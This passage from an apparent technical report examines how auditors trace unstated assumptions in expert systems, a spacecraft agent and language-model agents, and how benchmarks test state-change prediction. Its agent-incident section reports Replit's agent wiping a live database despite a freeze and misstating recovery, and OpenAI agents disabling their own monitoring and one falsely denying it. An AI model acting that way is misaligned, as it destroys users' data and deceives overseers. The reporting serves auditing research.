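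The three older programs show what an auditor can do with written rules in general, but not how a system with 52 written frame axioms would have fared, because none of them contained textbook frame axioms. The best documented of their faults is a missed change.

### Gaps and clashes in ONCOCIN's rules

Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic used ONCOCIN for patients on experimental treatment programmes. Each rule set one value, such as a drug dose, for a stated treatment under stated conditions. Some were *default rules*, which the program tried only when every ordinary rule had failed. Rule 76, for example, raised the previous dose of the drug Cytoxan by 50 milligrams per square metre, as long as the patient's blood counts gave no reason to lower it.

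*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checks such rules for faults without running them on any patient. For each group of rules that set the same parameter for the same treatment, the program makes a table of every combination of the conditions they mention. If two ordinary rules apply in the same combination and give different values, they conflict. If they give the same value, one of them is redundant. If no rule applies, the program reports that one may be missing.

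Their example concerns seven rules for Cytoxan, just after the builders had added one rule and deleted another. The rules mention three conditions with two values each, which makes eight combinations:

| Blood counts call for a lower dose | Treatment cycle | Cycle after radiation | Rules that apply | Checker's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | first | first | 80, default 76 | no problem |
| yes | first | first | 667, 67 | redundancy |
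| no | first | other | default 76 | no problem |
| yes | first | other | none | missing rule |
| no | other | first | 82, default 76 | no problem |
| yes | other | first | 600, 69 | conflict |
| no | other | other | default 76 | no problem |
| yes | other | other | none | missing rule |

In the conflicting pair, rule 69 lowers the dose because of the blood counts and rule 600 does not. ONCOCIN used the first rule that supplied a value, so the patient's dose would have depended on which of the two it tried first, and the doctor would have seen no sign of a problem. The two gaps would have been easier to notice, because ONCOCIN would have produced no dose. The checker finds them only because rule 76, the default, has a condition about blood counts. Without that condition, the default would cover all eight combinations, the checker would report nothing missing, and some patients who needed a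 lower dose would get a higher one.

In a later book chapter, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the same team, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, reported that running the checker regularly during ONCOCIN's construction revealed rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also revealed conflicts and redundancies, which generally arose because someone had attached a rule to the wrong treatment. The chapter gives no counts of the faults the checker caught or missed. But the checker found these faults before the full program was running, and it reported each one with the numbers of the rules involved or a description of the situation that no rule covered.

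The checker also raised false alarms. Of the faults it looked for, only conflicts between rules were certain to be errors. It also flagged combinations of conditions that no rule covered, and some of these could never occur. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, and the resulting discussion led the builders to replace several yes-or-no conditions with a single condition that had several values. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a similar program for expert systems built with Lockheed's software. CHECK also looks for circular chains of rules.

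A more serious limit is that the table only has columns for conditions the rules already mention. If kidney function mattered to the dose but no rule referred to it, the table would have no column for it, and every row could look complete. The checker also couldn't tell that a dose was medically wrong if only one rule supplied it. The office designer who had never thought about public links faced the same limit.

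### R1 and the growth of its rules

Digital Equipment Corporation sold VAX computers with so many options that most orders were one of a kind. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the McDermott behind the Yale shooting problem) wrote R1, a program that took an order, added any parts the customer had forgotten, and drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components went. McDermott (1980) concluded in *R1* that refining and extending the knowledge of such a system is "quite easy".

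*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981), an early history of R1, gives unusually good figures on how the program's faults were found. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others, and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put R1 into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon, but from May to December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders.

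The reports fell into five classes of roughly equal size: a wrong description of a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order as entered, and a misunderstanding by the person complaining. Wrong and missing rules therefore account for about two-fifths of the reports, or 16 per cent of orders. McDermott's explanation is that the 50 test orders were a tiny fraction of those R1 could encounter.

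These errors were visible mainly because of how the factories worked. A technical editor who had previously configured the machines by hand checked R1's diagrams before technicians built anything from them. An engineer then classified each complaint and passed it to whoever maintained the component data, the rules or the paperwork. For complaints about the rules, this amounted to tracing a failure to one assumption, or a missing one, and correcting it.

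Other assumptions took longer to discover. R1 laid out cabinets in a straight line, as if every customer had an indefinitely long room, and so could not work out the exact length of some cables. It also added the missing parts to every incomplete order, about 20 per cent of all orders. In July 1980, after half a year of regular use, a factory manager complained because the factories didn't want these parts added. They built what they could and asked the customer about the rest. McDermott was taken aback, since adding parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. The rules about components were right in these cases, but the designers had misunderstood what the factory needed. The repair took about 50 new rules and less than a month of one person's work.

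R1 could absorb such additions with almost no change to the existing rules, which supports McDermott's early optimism. But he also found that piecemeal growth had made the rules "convoluted" and harder for maintainers to understand. When his group rewrote the program in 1980, it shrank from about 750 rules to 500. The group removed about 150 rules because they were redundant, because one general rule could replace several, or because there was a simpler way to do the job.

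The number of rules then grew again. Polit, writing as a Digital employee in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), puts the total at 2,500 and recalls that the company's own staff needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over the program's maintenance. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or some 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new language. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of undated lecture notes, puts the program's accuracy by 1986 at 95 to 98 per cent.

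Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, argue that rules anyone can read are still hard to maintain because nobody usually specifies what a given rule is for. Two features of R1's design suggest a similar explanation. McDermott grouped the rules by subtask so that each rule could assume certain things about the state of the work, which kept the rules short but left those assumptions out of their text. And when two rules applied at once, the rule language could select the one that matched more of the data, on the assumption that someone had written it for a special case. Adding a rule could therefore change which cases an old rule handled, even if the old rule's wording stayed the same. R1 also updated some entries in a working memory and left the others unchanged, as STRIPS did, so it was open to the same silent errors.

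### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology. The agent had a planner, a component that diagnosed faults, and an *executive* that carried out plans by running many tasks at once. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the agent took over at 11:04 on a Monday morning. At about seven the next morning, its operators realised that it had not given the ion engine the planned order to stop thrusting. Telemetry suggested that the agent was otherwise healthy.

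The fault lay in a loop that one of the executive's tasks ran over and over. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, print the code, which works as follows:

1. The task compares a counter of events with the value it recorded last time.
2. If the counter has not changed, the task goes to sleep until the next event.
3. When it continues, it records the new value and signals a second task.

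This works only if no event arrives between the comparison and the start of the sleep. The program therefore relies on a persistence assumption, that a counter unchanged in step 1 is still unchanged when step 2 takes effect, but no line of the program stated it. On the spacecraft, an event did arrive in that gap, so the first task slept through it and waited for another. Only the second task could produce that event, and it was waiting for a signal from the first, so neither could continue. Programmers call this a *deadlock*. The remedy is a *critical section*, which makes the assumption true by keeping other tasks from running between the comparison and the sleep.

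In this report's terms, the task's error was a missed change, and the software raised no alarm. People noticed because they were following the flight around the clock with the plan in front of them. The team had found the missing critical section by late that afternoon. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had never produced the deadlock, because it depended on very unlikely timing.

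In 1997 a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same mistake in another part of the executive. They used SPIN, a *model checker*, which searches every order in which the steps of several tasks can interleave. SPIN can't read the original program, so the group spent 12 person-weeks turning about 3,000 lines of it into a 500-line model. Checking the model took about a week, with each run taking between half a second and 20 seconds, and revealed five errors. One was this mistake, a comparison followed by a sleep with no critical section around them, and the group recommended adding one. Other programmers then made the same mistake in a part of the executive written after the 1997 analysis, and that code flew on the spacecraft.

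After the flight, the Ames group tried to find the fault from the source code, without contacting the people who had already found it. They knew it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Between Friday afternoon and Saturday, some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who did not know where the suspected error was, built a model by Sunday morning, and the checker reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight. Members of both groups had recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped a good deal. Still, in one weekend, outsiders working from the source code traced a fault that depended on rare timing to one unwritten assumption.

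The team quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers refused to send it because nobody had tested it enough and they judged a second deadlock very unlikely. The team designed a six-hour exercise instead, and the agent met its remaining objectives on the Friday with the fault still in place. In the months before the flight, a review board had similarly turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes to the agent's software, including six of the last ten, because each change called earlier tests into question. Nayak and colleagues describe the choice as either flying modified code with little evidence that it was sound or restricting the scenario to avoid the known bug. Changing the code was easier than showing that everything else still worked as before.

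During that week's Friday run, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state. The agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state was no longer accurate. The mismatch proved harmless, and a week later the team was still looking for the cause.

### Whether large rule sets are as opaque as networks

R1's later history supports Zachary Lipton's argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton distinguishes several senses of transparency, including whether a person can work through the whole model's calculation in a reasonable time and whether each part of the model has its own intuitive explanation.

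R1, with its 6,200 rules, fails the whole-model standard. It does better by the standard of separate parts because its rules translate into readable English, but a reader who understands every word of a rule may still not know what it presupposes or which newer rule will displace it. R1 is a strong counterexample to any case for written assumptions that depends on someone being able to read them all.

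Nobody has to read all the rules, because other programs can check them. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, too many for a person to compare but manageable for a computer. ONCOCIN's checker avoided most such comparisons by first sorting the rules into small groups. A maintainer investigating a complaint about one order doesn't need the whole set either. R1 took about 1,000 steps to configure a typical order, so the maintainer could in principle follow a log of about 1,000 rule applications, each with its conditions and effect. A single parameter in a neural network has no such stated condition or effect. Lipton's comparison is also with a *compact* network, whereas a language model has billions of parameters.

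But this legibility takes work to use, and it covers only what somebody has chosen to check. The Ames group needed three months of labour to model a few thousand lines, and the flaw returned in code outside the model. ONCOCIN's tables double in size with each further yes-or-no condition, so 20 conditions in one group would give more than a million rows. R1's rules would probably have been even harder to tabulate, because they depended on a working memory that changed at every step. Lipton's objection therefore refutes the claim that written rules are easy for people to survey, but not the narrower claim that an auditor with enough time and money to set up an exact question about the rules can get an exact answer.

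### Agents that deleted data or weakened monitoring

An auditor of an AI agent usually has the commands it issued, the text it produced and the state of the files afterwards, and sometimes these are enough to explain a failure. Benj Edwards of the news site Ars Technica recounted two cases in *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes* (2025), and in one of them the user could reconstruct the failure from the commands.

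A product manager asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move the contents of a folder into a new one. According to the manager's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent assumed it had succeeded and tried to move the files there. On Windows, moving a file to a missing folder can rename the file to that folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before it.

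The agent's wrong beliefs are enough to explain this case, even if it followed every instruction. Its first error was a false change, because it believed it had created the folder when nothing had happened. Its second was a missed change, because it assumed the files it had already moved were unchanged. The assumption that moving one file leaves the others alone is sound as long as the destination exists. In logic, it would be a frame axiom with a missing condition, like the one that lets a program prove that a dropped vase is intact.

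The reconstruction is convincing because the failed command is consistent with the overwriting, but it can't show whether the agent misread the reply to the first command or ignored it. Either way, an instruction to list the folder's contents before moving anything would have prevented the loss. The user can write that instruction but cannot edit the default that led to the mistake.

The other case Edwards describes is harder to trace. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent breached this preservation requirement by running a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

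It is unclear whether the agent also held a wrong belief. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent generated the explanation that it had seen empty query results and panicked. If it took those results to mean that the data was already gone, it assumed a change that had not happened and may have expected its command to destroy nothing. But an agent that foresaw the loss and gave it no weight could have issued the same command. The explanation does not settle which happened, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its own conduct whatever the actual cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he later found that he could. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects the live data in either case but does not change the agent's assumptions.

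OpenAI described two cases in which its own agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). The fault was again a breached requirement, in this case that the monitoring stay in place. The agents may have been mistaken about what they were allowed to do, but there is no sign that they were wrong about what their actions would change. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

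One of the agents later falsely denied what it had done. An auditor who relied on its answer would have recorded the monitoring as unchanged. This is a practical problem for any audit that lists an agent's assumptions by asking the agent about them. ONCOCIN did not have this problem because its checker worked on the same rules that the program used to set doses.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What was at fault | How it came to light | How far people could trace and correct it |
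|---|---|---|---|
| ONCOCIN, Cytoxan doses | conflicting and missing rules | a checking program, during construction | traced to numbered rules or an uncovered situation; the builders could edit or add rules |
| R1, wrong and missing rules | wrong or incomplete beliefs about components | factory staff checking its diagrams | traced by class of fault; corrections grew harder as the rules multiplied |
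| R1, incomplete orders | a misunderstood requirement | a manager's complaint, half a year into regular use | traced; about 50 new rules |
| Remote Agent | a wrong belief (missed change) | operators, about 20 hours after the start | traced the same day; the mission declined the patch |
| Gemini CLI | wrong beliefs (a false change, then a missed change) | the user, who found files missing | probably traced, from the commands; the user could only add an instruction |
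| Replit's agent | a breached requirement, perhaps with a wrong belief | the user, while working with the agent | not traced to one assumption; the company separated the databases |
| OpenAI's agents | a breached requirement | an account by OpenAI | OpenAI had no satisfying explanation |

People traced the rule-based failures more exactly, partly because the rules were written down and partly because of who reported the failures. The accounts of ONCOCIN, R1 and the Remote Agent come mostly from people who had the source code, some of whom also had a checking method to demonstrate. The two deletions became public through users who could not look inside the model. OpenAI has access to its own models and still could not explain what its agents had done, so its case is better evidence of a real difference between rule-based and learned systems than the two deletions are. However, it is a single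 disclosure, and it concerns a breach of permission rather than persistence.

These case reports can't be used to calculate failure rates. A silent error is recorded only if somebody later runs into its consequences and publishes them. Nobody reports a broken link if nobody opens it, and nobody reported a stale fact that a rule-based program carried forward unnoticed. Even R1's figure of 40 per cent depended on a reporting form that Digital introduced in 1980 and on editors who checked the diagrams, and about a fifth of the forms described no real problem. The accounts of agents leave out how many comparable tasks went well. Researchers have used controlled tests to measure how often agents overstep their limits. The researchers set the tasks in advance and inspect every outcome, including those that nobody would have complained about.

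## Tests of how well language models predict what changes and what does not

Nobody could tell from the log of the Replit case whether the agent had expected its command to destroy anything. A prediction test avoids this ambiguity because the model states only what it expects the world to look like after an action, not whether the action is a good idea. When the world is software, researchers can run the action and compare the prediction with the result.

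### Predicting one action with the tool's code in view

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model could replace the software simulations used to train agents. It uses 167 small simulated systems, such as a fund manager's records or a login service. Each of the 400 samples gives the model a system's complete state, a call to one of its tools and that tool's source code. The model has to write the reply that the tool would return and list every entry that the call adds, modifies or deletes. Liu and colleagues obtained the right answers by running the code.

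They score the two parts separately. *Feedback Match* is 1 if the predicted reply is identical to the real one, and 0 otherwise. For *Config Match*, they apply the model's list of changes, Δ̂, to the old state s and compare the result with the real new state s′:

$$\hat{s}' = \text{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta}), \qquad \text{Config Match} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{s}' = s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

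In the office, the correct list for archiving is the folder, the editing rights and the public link. A model that lists only two of these scores zero.

Anything the model leaves off its list of changes carries over from the old state, as in STRIPS, so an empty list means that nothing has changed. A program that always returned an empty list would score 25 per cent, because 100 of the 400 calls either fail or succeed without changing anything. The seven models that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 32.5 and 42.3 per cent.

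Those models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5, all with their reasoning modes switched off. On the calls that change nothing, they matched the state 97.5 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of call. That comes to two errors in 700 predictions. On the 300 calls that do change something, they matched it only 10 to 23 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues also synthesized a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from zero to twelve, which gave a similar pattern:

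| Changes due | States exactly right, original 400 samples (lowest to highest model) | States exactly right, larger set of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Difficulty depends on whether the changes follow a pattern, as well as on how many there are. One call makes ten changes by blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and all six models in the paper's analysis of that call got it right. They only had to repeat one pattern ten times. Almost all of them failed on calls that change five unrelated entries.

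When five or more changes were due, many models listed none. Some of these lists were empty because the model expected the call to fail, not because it applied an extreme default of "unchanged". For example, one call adds three wildlife sightings, made about eleven days apart, to a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would reject them as duplicates within one minute, and three other models predicted that it would reject their latitudes as invalid. The code contains neither condition, and the latitudes were valid. These models were wrong about the conditions for the action but may have known its effects.

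### Right replies with wrong states

Another call checks a one-time password. It should change five entries, including the time of the check and a flag that marks the user as verified. Three models gave exactly the right replies, but they all listed the same three entries and left out the time and the flag.

The models often gave the right reply but predicted the wrong state. Liu and colleagues report that on calls with three or more changes, 50 to 64 per cent of the wrong state predictions by DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came with an exactly correct reply. Their appendix mostly gives higher shares. Of its 16 figures for these models on calls with three to six changes, 15 lie between 58 and 90 per cent and one is 23 per cent. The models got the state wrong in 81 to 92 per cent of calls with three or more changes, so even on the lower estimate, at least 40 per cent of all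 such calls ended with the right reply and the wrong state.

The larger set contains a more extreme case, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the exact reply but never the right state on all 100 calls with three changes each. Such a uniform result suggests that the synthesized calls have a lot in common, so it probably reflects one kind of call more than the model in general.

Liu and colleagues worry that an agent training inside a simulated system would see a plausible reply while the simulated state was wrong. The figures are also relevant to agents that use real tools. Suppose the office agent expects archiving to produce the reply "Report archived" and to leave the link working. The file store returns that reply, so nothing prompts the agent to check whether the link still works. The share of wrong states with right replies thus estimates how often a tool's reply would fail to reveal a wrong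 expectation. The estimate is indirect because a real agent can inspect the files afterwards and some of the wrong entries would never matter.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 showed the opposite pattern. They often returned only the message inside the tool's reply and left off the structure around it, so their replies didn't match exactly. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models might be safer in a system that treats mismatched replies as a warning. But Claude's replies matched on only 12 per cent of the calls that change something, so the system would have given a warning on the other 88 per cent, whether or not the state was right. With reasoning mode on, Claude's exact replies on these calls rose from 12 to 61 per cent, while its exact states rose only from 17 to 20 per cent. Most of its errors had been detectable because of how it formatted its replies, so many would go undetected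 with reasoning mode on.

### How far the scoring exaggerates the errors

Config Match can give a nearly correct prediction a score of zero. In the one-time password example, Qwen3.5 identified all five entries but put the time of the check 34 seconds late. It scored zero, as did GPT-5.4, which listed no changes. No model could have known the exact time, because the tool reads it from the clock when it runs. Some tools also build the name of a new record from the time, so a model can describe the rest of the record correctly and still fail.

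Such values occur in 23 to 28 per cent of the wrong predictions for calls where three or more changes were due, according to figures from Liu and colleagues for six of the models. If all of these predictions were counted as correct, the best of the six models would match the state in about 42 per cent of those calls instead of 19 per cent. This is a generous count, since many of the predictions contain other mistakes. The scoring therefore accounts for a good part of the low figures, but even the best model would still be wrong in more than half of those calls.

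The remaining errors often involve background changes. For example, returning rented equipment also creates a log record, which five of six models left out. Among wrong predictions where three or more changes were due, models left out newly created entries in 68 to 79 per cent of the cases that required them, and left out modified entries much less often. The office link is a modified entry, so this result does not apply to it directly, but it is consistent with a general tendency of models to predict an action's main result and miss its side effects.

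Some groups in the original benchmark are very small. Only 20 calls fail, and when samples are grouped by number of changes, some groups above seven changes have only four to six samples, so one answer can move their scores by about 20 percentage points. The larger set removes this problem but does not separate the effect of the number of changes from the effects of complicated code or unpredictable values.

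In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report results with reasoning modes, which are meant for following code step by step. With these modes on, the seven models matched the state on 19 to 25 per cent of the calls that change something, compared with 10 to 23 per cent without them. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained most, from 10 to 19 per cent, and GPT-5.4 did not improve. All seven are older than the leading models of late 2026, for which nobody seems to have published scores on this test.

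Liu and colleagues call their method *constraint-driven* simulation because each prompt includes the current state and the tool's rules, so the model does not have to infer them from the conversation so far. They did not run the same samples with only the conversation history, so they did not measure how much including this information helps. They also trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples in this format. It matched the state in 45.3 per cent of all samples, slightly more than the best large model, but in only 2 per cent of those with five changes. In a pipeline that builds training environments, it raised the number that passed a quality filter from 191 to 204 and cut costs by over 90 per cent, although Liu and colleagues warn that the filter resembles the model's training data.

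In one experiment, they trained a version of the small model only on calls that change something. On calls that change nothing, this version matched the state 96 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the model before any such training. Examples of change were evidently enough to teach it when to leave the state unchanged. But it never produced the right reply to calls that change nothing, because it tended to report success even when the call had failed.

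### Learned expectations that override written rules

The prompt in this test includes the rules and the current state, so a model's errors cannot come from missing information. Some come from learned assumptions about how such systems usually work. In one sample, four models set the status of returned equipment to the same plausible value, which appears nowhere in the code. In another, the state lists a task as "in progress" and the call marks it as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed and listed no changes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that task managers usually guard against completing a task twice, and that this outweighed the state given in the prompt.

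An older test, *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), found the same problem with indirect effects. It describes eight standard planning puzzles in English and asks what is true after up to 19 actions. It distinguishes fluents that actions change directly, fluents that depend on other fluents, and properties that no action changes, such as whether two locations are connected. Some questions add new rules about indirect effects. In the block-stacking puzzle, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and nobody is holding it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can make the lower block stable, even though the description of lifting doesn't mention stability.

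When the models had to write out the answer, GPT-4o got none of the questions with these added rules right. It often did not mention the new fluents, even though the prompt defined them. Handa and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original puzzles and that it answered from memory. The reasoning model o1-preview got 18.4 per cent right, which the paper's margins of error suggest was 7 of only 38 questions. Both models did much better when they only had to answer true or false, but guessing would get about half of those questions right.

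These models are now more than two years old, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that marked most of the written answers was an imperfect judge, so the scores are best treated as a historical record. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) relates the mistakes language models make on such tests to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. The way GPT-4o failed still matters because the office agent could fail in the same way. The agent's designer might add the sentence "a public link works only while the report is in the Current folder", and the agent might still answer from what it had learned about file stores where links survive a move.

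Handa and colleagues also found that as action sequences grew longer, the models did worse on properties that no action changes, while their accuracy on directly changed fluents held steady. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of facts that no action mentions. This seems to conflict with the newer test's near-perfect scores on calls that change nothing, but that test's format may account for some of the apparent skill. Its state carries over automatically unless the model lists a change, whereas Handa and colleagues' models had to work out for themselves what was still true.

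*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) shows little about how well models predict what stays the same, because it scores answers to only one prompt, about finding the way to a library, and has no known next state to compare them with. It also uses GPT-4o as the judge, although GPT-4o is one of the models being tested.

### Many actions in a row

An agent usually takes many actions and must work out the current state of the world from a long record of them, without being given a fresh copy of the state before each one. An agent that ignored the record and relied on the initial state would still be right about everything that had not changed since.

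*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tests whether models can keep track of a situation as it changes. In one task, three people stand in a line and swap places up to ten times, and the model says whether one person is now to the left or right of another. The paper compares each model with a *stateless* baseline that ignores all the swaps. GPT-4o answered nearly every question correctly. GPT-3.5 fell to about the level of the baseline after two or three swaps, but guessing between the two possible answers would give about the same score.

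In a further experiment, Rezaee and colleagues asked only about pairs of people whose order had changed since the start. Models that coped with a few swaps but failed after many did worse on these questions than on randomly chosen ones, which suggests they had been answering some of the random questions from the initial state. Increasing the line from three people to five did not lower accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that a random question about five people more often concerns two whose order no swap has affected. A model that assumes nothing has changed can therefore do better on a test that looks harder.

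Another approach tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Two routes to the same place should allow the same continuations, and two routes to different places should allow at least some different ones. The models almost always proposed legal turns but often failed these tests. A street map reconstructed from their output contained impossible streets, and the models performed poorly when given detours. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained to predict orbits did not apply Newton's laws when adapted to related tasks.

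An auditor could use the same idea in the office. Renaming the report and then archiving it leads to the same state as archiving it and then renaming it, so an agent should give the same answers about the report after either sequence. If its answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the auditor has learned this without taking a state diff. But an agent that wrongly predicts that links survive archiving will make the same mistake in either order and pass, so coherence tests can supplement a comparison with the real files but not replace it.

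How hard it is to keep track also depends on what the actions do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems into four levels. It represents updates as elements of a finite *monoid*, a finite set with an associative way of combining any two elements into one and a neutral element that changes nothing. A sequence of updates w₁, w₂, …, wₙ then has a single net effect,

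$$w = w_1 \circ w_2 \circ \cdots \circ w_n,$$

and tracking the state means working out which element w is. A theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 states that every finite monoid can be built from a few kinds of simple parts. The level of a problem depends on which parts it needs:

| Level | What its typical part does | Example from the office |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | an update, once made, is permanent | archiving breaks the public link for good |
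| aperiodic | the latest update replaces earlier ones | the folder the report was last moved to |
| soluble | updates add up in a cycle | a switch that turns sharing on or off at each press |
| general finite | updates exchange values between items | reports that repeatedly swap file names |

The StateBench benchmark has sequences of up to 64,000 updates at each level. In its easiest sequences, every update assigns a variable the value it started with, so the final state equals the initial one. A model that always predicted no change would get all of these right.

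Four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) all did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, accuracy fell as the sequences grew, reaching the level of guessing somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. So newer models keep track of ordinary overwriting over long records, which covers most of what the office agent does, but they have difficulty with updates whose result depends on the current value.

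A single mistake is also more likely to affect the final result on the harder levels. The researchers measured the share of steps at which a different value could change that result. The median was 8 per cent on the two easier levels, where later updates usually overwrite a mistake, and about 75 per cent on the two harder ones. In a set of short Python programs, many had very low shares and many had very high ones, so the harder kind of tracking also occurs outside artificial puzzles.

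Wording also affected accuracy, at least for smaller open models. The researchers presented identical sequences in six forms, including spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people moving between rooms. Small models answered the easiest sequences almost perfectly when the updates concerned "magic numbers" hidden in a text, a format familiar from another benchmark. When the same updates concerned spreadsheet cells, the models scored close to chance and could not reliably report that a cell still held its original value. A frame axiom means the same thing however a question is worded, but a model may apply a persistence assumption under one wording and not another.

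### Which way the learned default leans

Over a single action, the learned default is biased towards "unchanged". Across the two sets of samples that Liu and colleagues used, the seven models wrongly altered the state in 5 of 1,400 predictions about calls that change nothing, and they often omitted entries that should have changed. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 once added a full analysis of Sony's shares to the state when the call was only for an analysis of Toyota's. The size of the bias is unknown because Liu and colleagues do not divide all the wrong states into missed changes, false changes and wrong values. The bias may weaken over long sequences, since the older models lost track of properties that no action had affected.

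An auditor should therefore expect missed changes to be the more common error after a single action. Only one or two of ten questions drawn at random from the 60 about the office would concern an effect, so it is better to ask the agent about every entry in the state diffs of the six actions. The auditor should also ask about a sample of unchanged fluents, to catch an agent that answers "changed" to everything. It also helps to vary the wording and repeat some questions after a long series of actions.

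The agent's description of what a tool will report is poor evidence that it can predict how the tool will change the state, because models often got the reply exactly right and the state wrong. Putting the tool's source code in the prompt does not ensure that the agent predicts the change correctly. The Python interpreter executes every line by construction, but the seven models, given the same code and starting state, reached its result in at most a quarter of the cases where something changed. If the office designer gives the agent the archiving tool's code, an auditor can see from the code that the link will break, but still has to test whether the agent expects it to.

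## Tests of what agents leave alone while doing a task

Prediction tests don't measure how much an agent disturbs when it does real work. An agent that wrongly expects the public link to survive archiving may do no lasting harm, because it can open the link afterwards and repair it, while an agent that expects the link to break may archive the report anyway. Researchers measure disturbance by letting agents carry out tasks in a disposable copy of an environment and then inspecting the copy, including parts unrelated to the task.

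### A rule against every unlisted change

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. Each copy stores its state in database tables, and each of the 224 tasks starts from the same data in every run. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a text about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. The scoring works as follows:

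1. The evaluator takes a snapshot of every table just before the agent starts and another when it has finished.
2. A program computes the state diff, which here lists every row that appeared, disappeared or changed.
3. The program compares the state diff with a list of expected changes. For the Argentina task, these are one deleted file and one file with a new tag.
4. It sets aside changes to fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update.
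5. If any change is left over, the agent scores zero for the task.

Pysklo and colleagues call this a *closed-world* rule. If ΔS is the state diff, A the list of expected changes and F the list of ignored fields, then

$$\text{clean} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta S \setminus \text{cover}(A, F) = \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where cover(A, F) is the set of changes that the two lists account for. The score is the number of expected changes the agent made, multiplied by this value. An agent that makes eight of ten expected changes gets eight points, but it gets none if it also deletes an unrelated record.

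Suppose the office designer writes one test task for each of the six actions and lists the eight effects the designer knows about. The rule then forbids changes in the other 52 action-fluent pairs, even though nobody has listed them. When the agent archives the report, the state diff contains the two expected changes and a third, the dead link, so the agent scores zero. The designer investigates and finds that the list was missing this effect. Once it is added, the list has nine effects, and the one rule replaces the 51 true frame axioms.

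Successor state axioms also treat a list of effects as complete, but there the designer's omission led to a silent error. The closed-world rule compares the same incomplete list with what really happened, so it flags the omitted effect. The designer still has to interpret the flag correctly. Someone who regards link status as a technical detail could put it on the ignore list, and the test would then pass any agent that breaks links. Pysklo and colleagues had people review every ignore list by hand.

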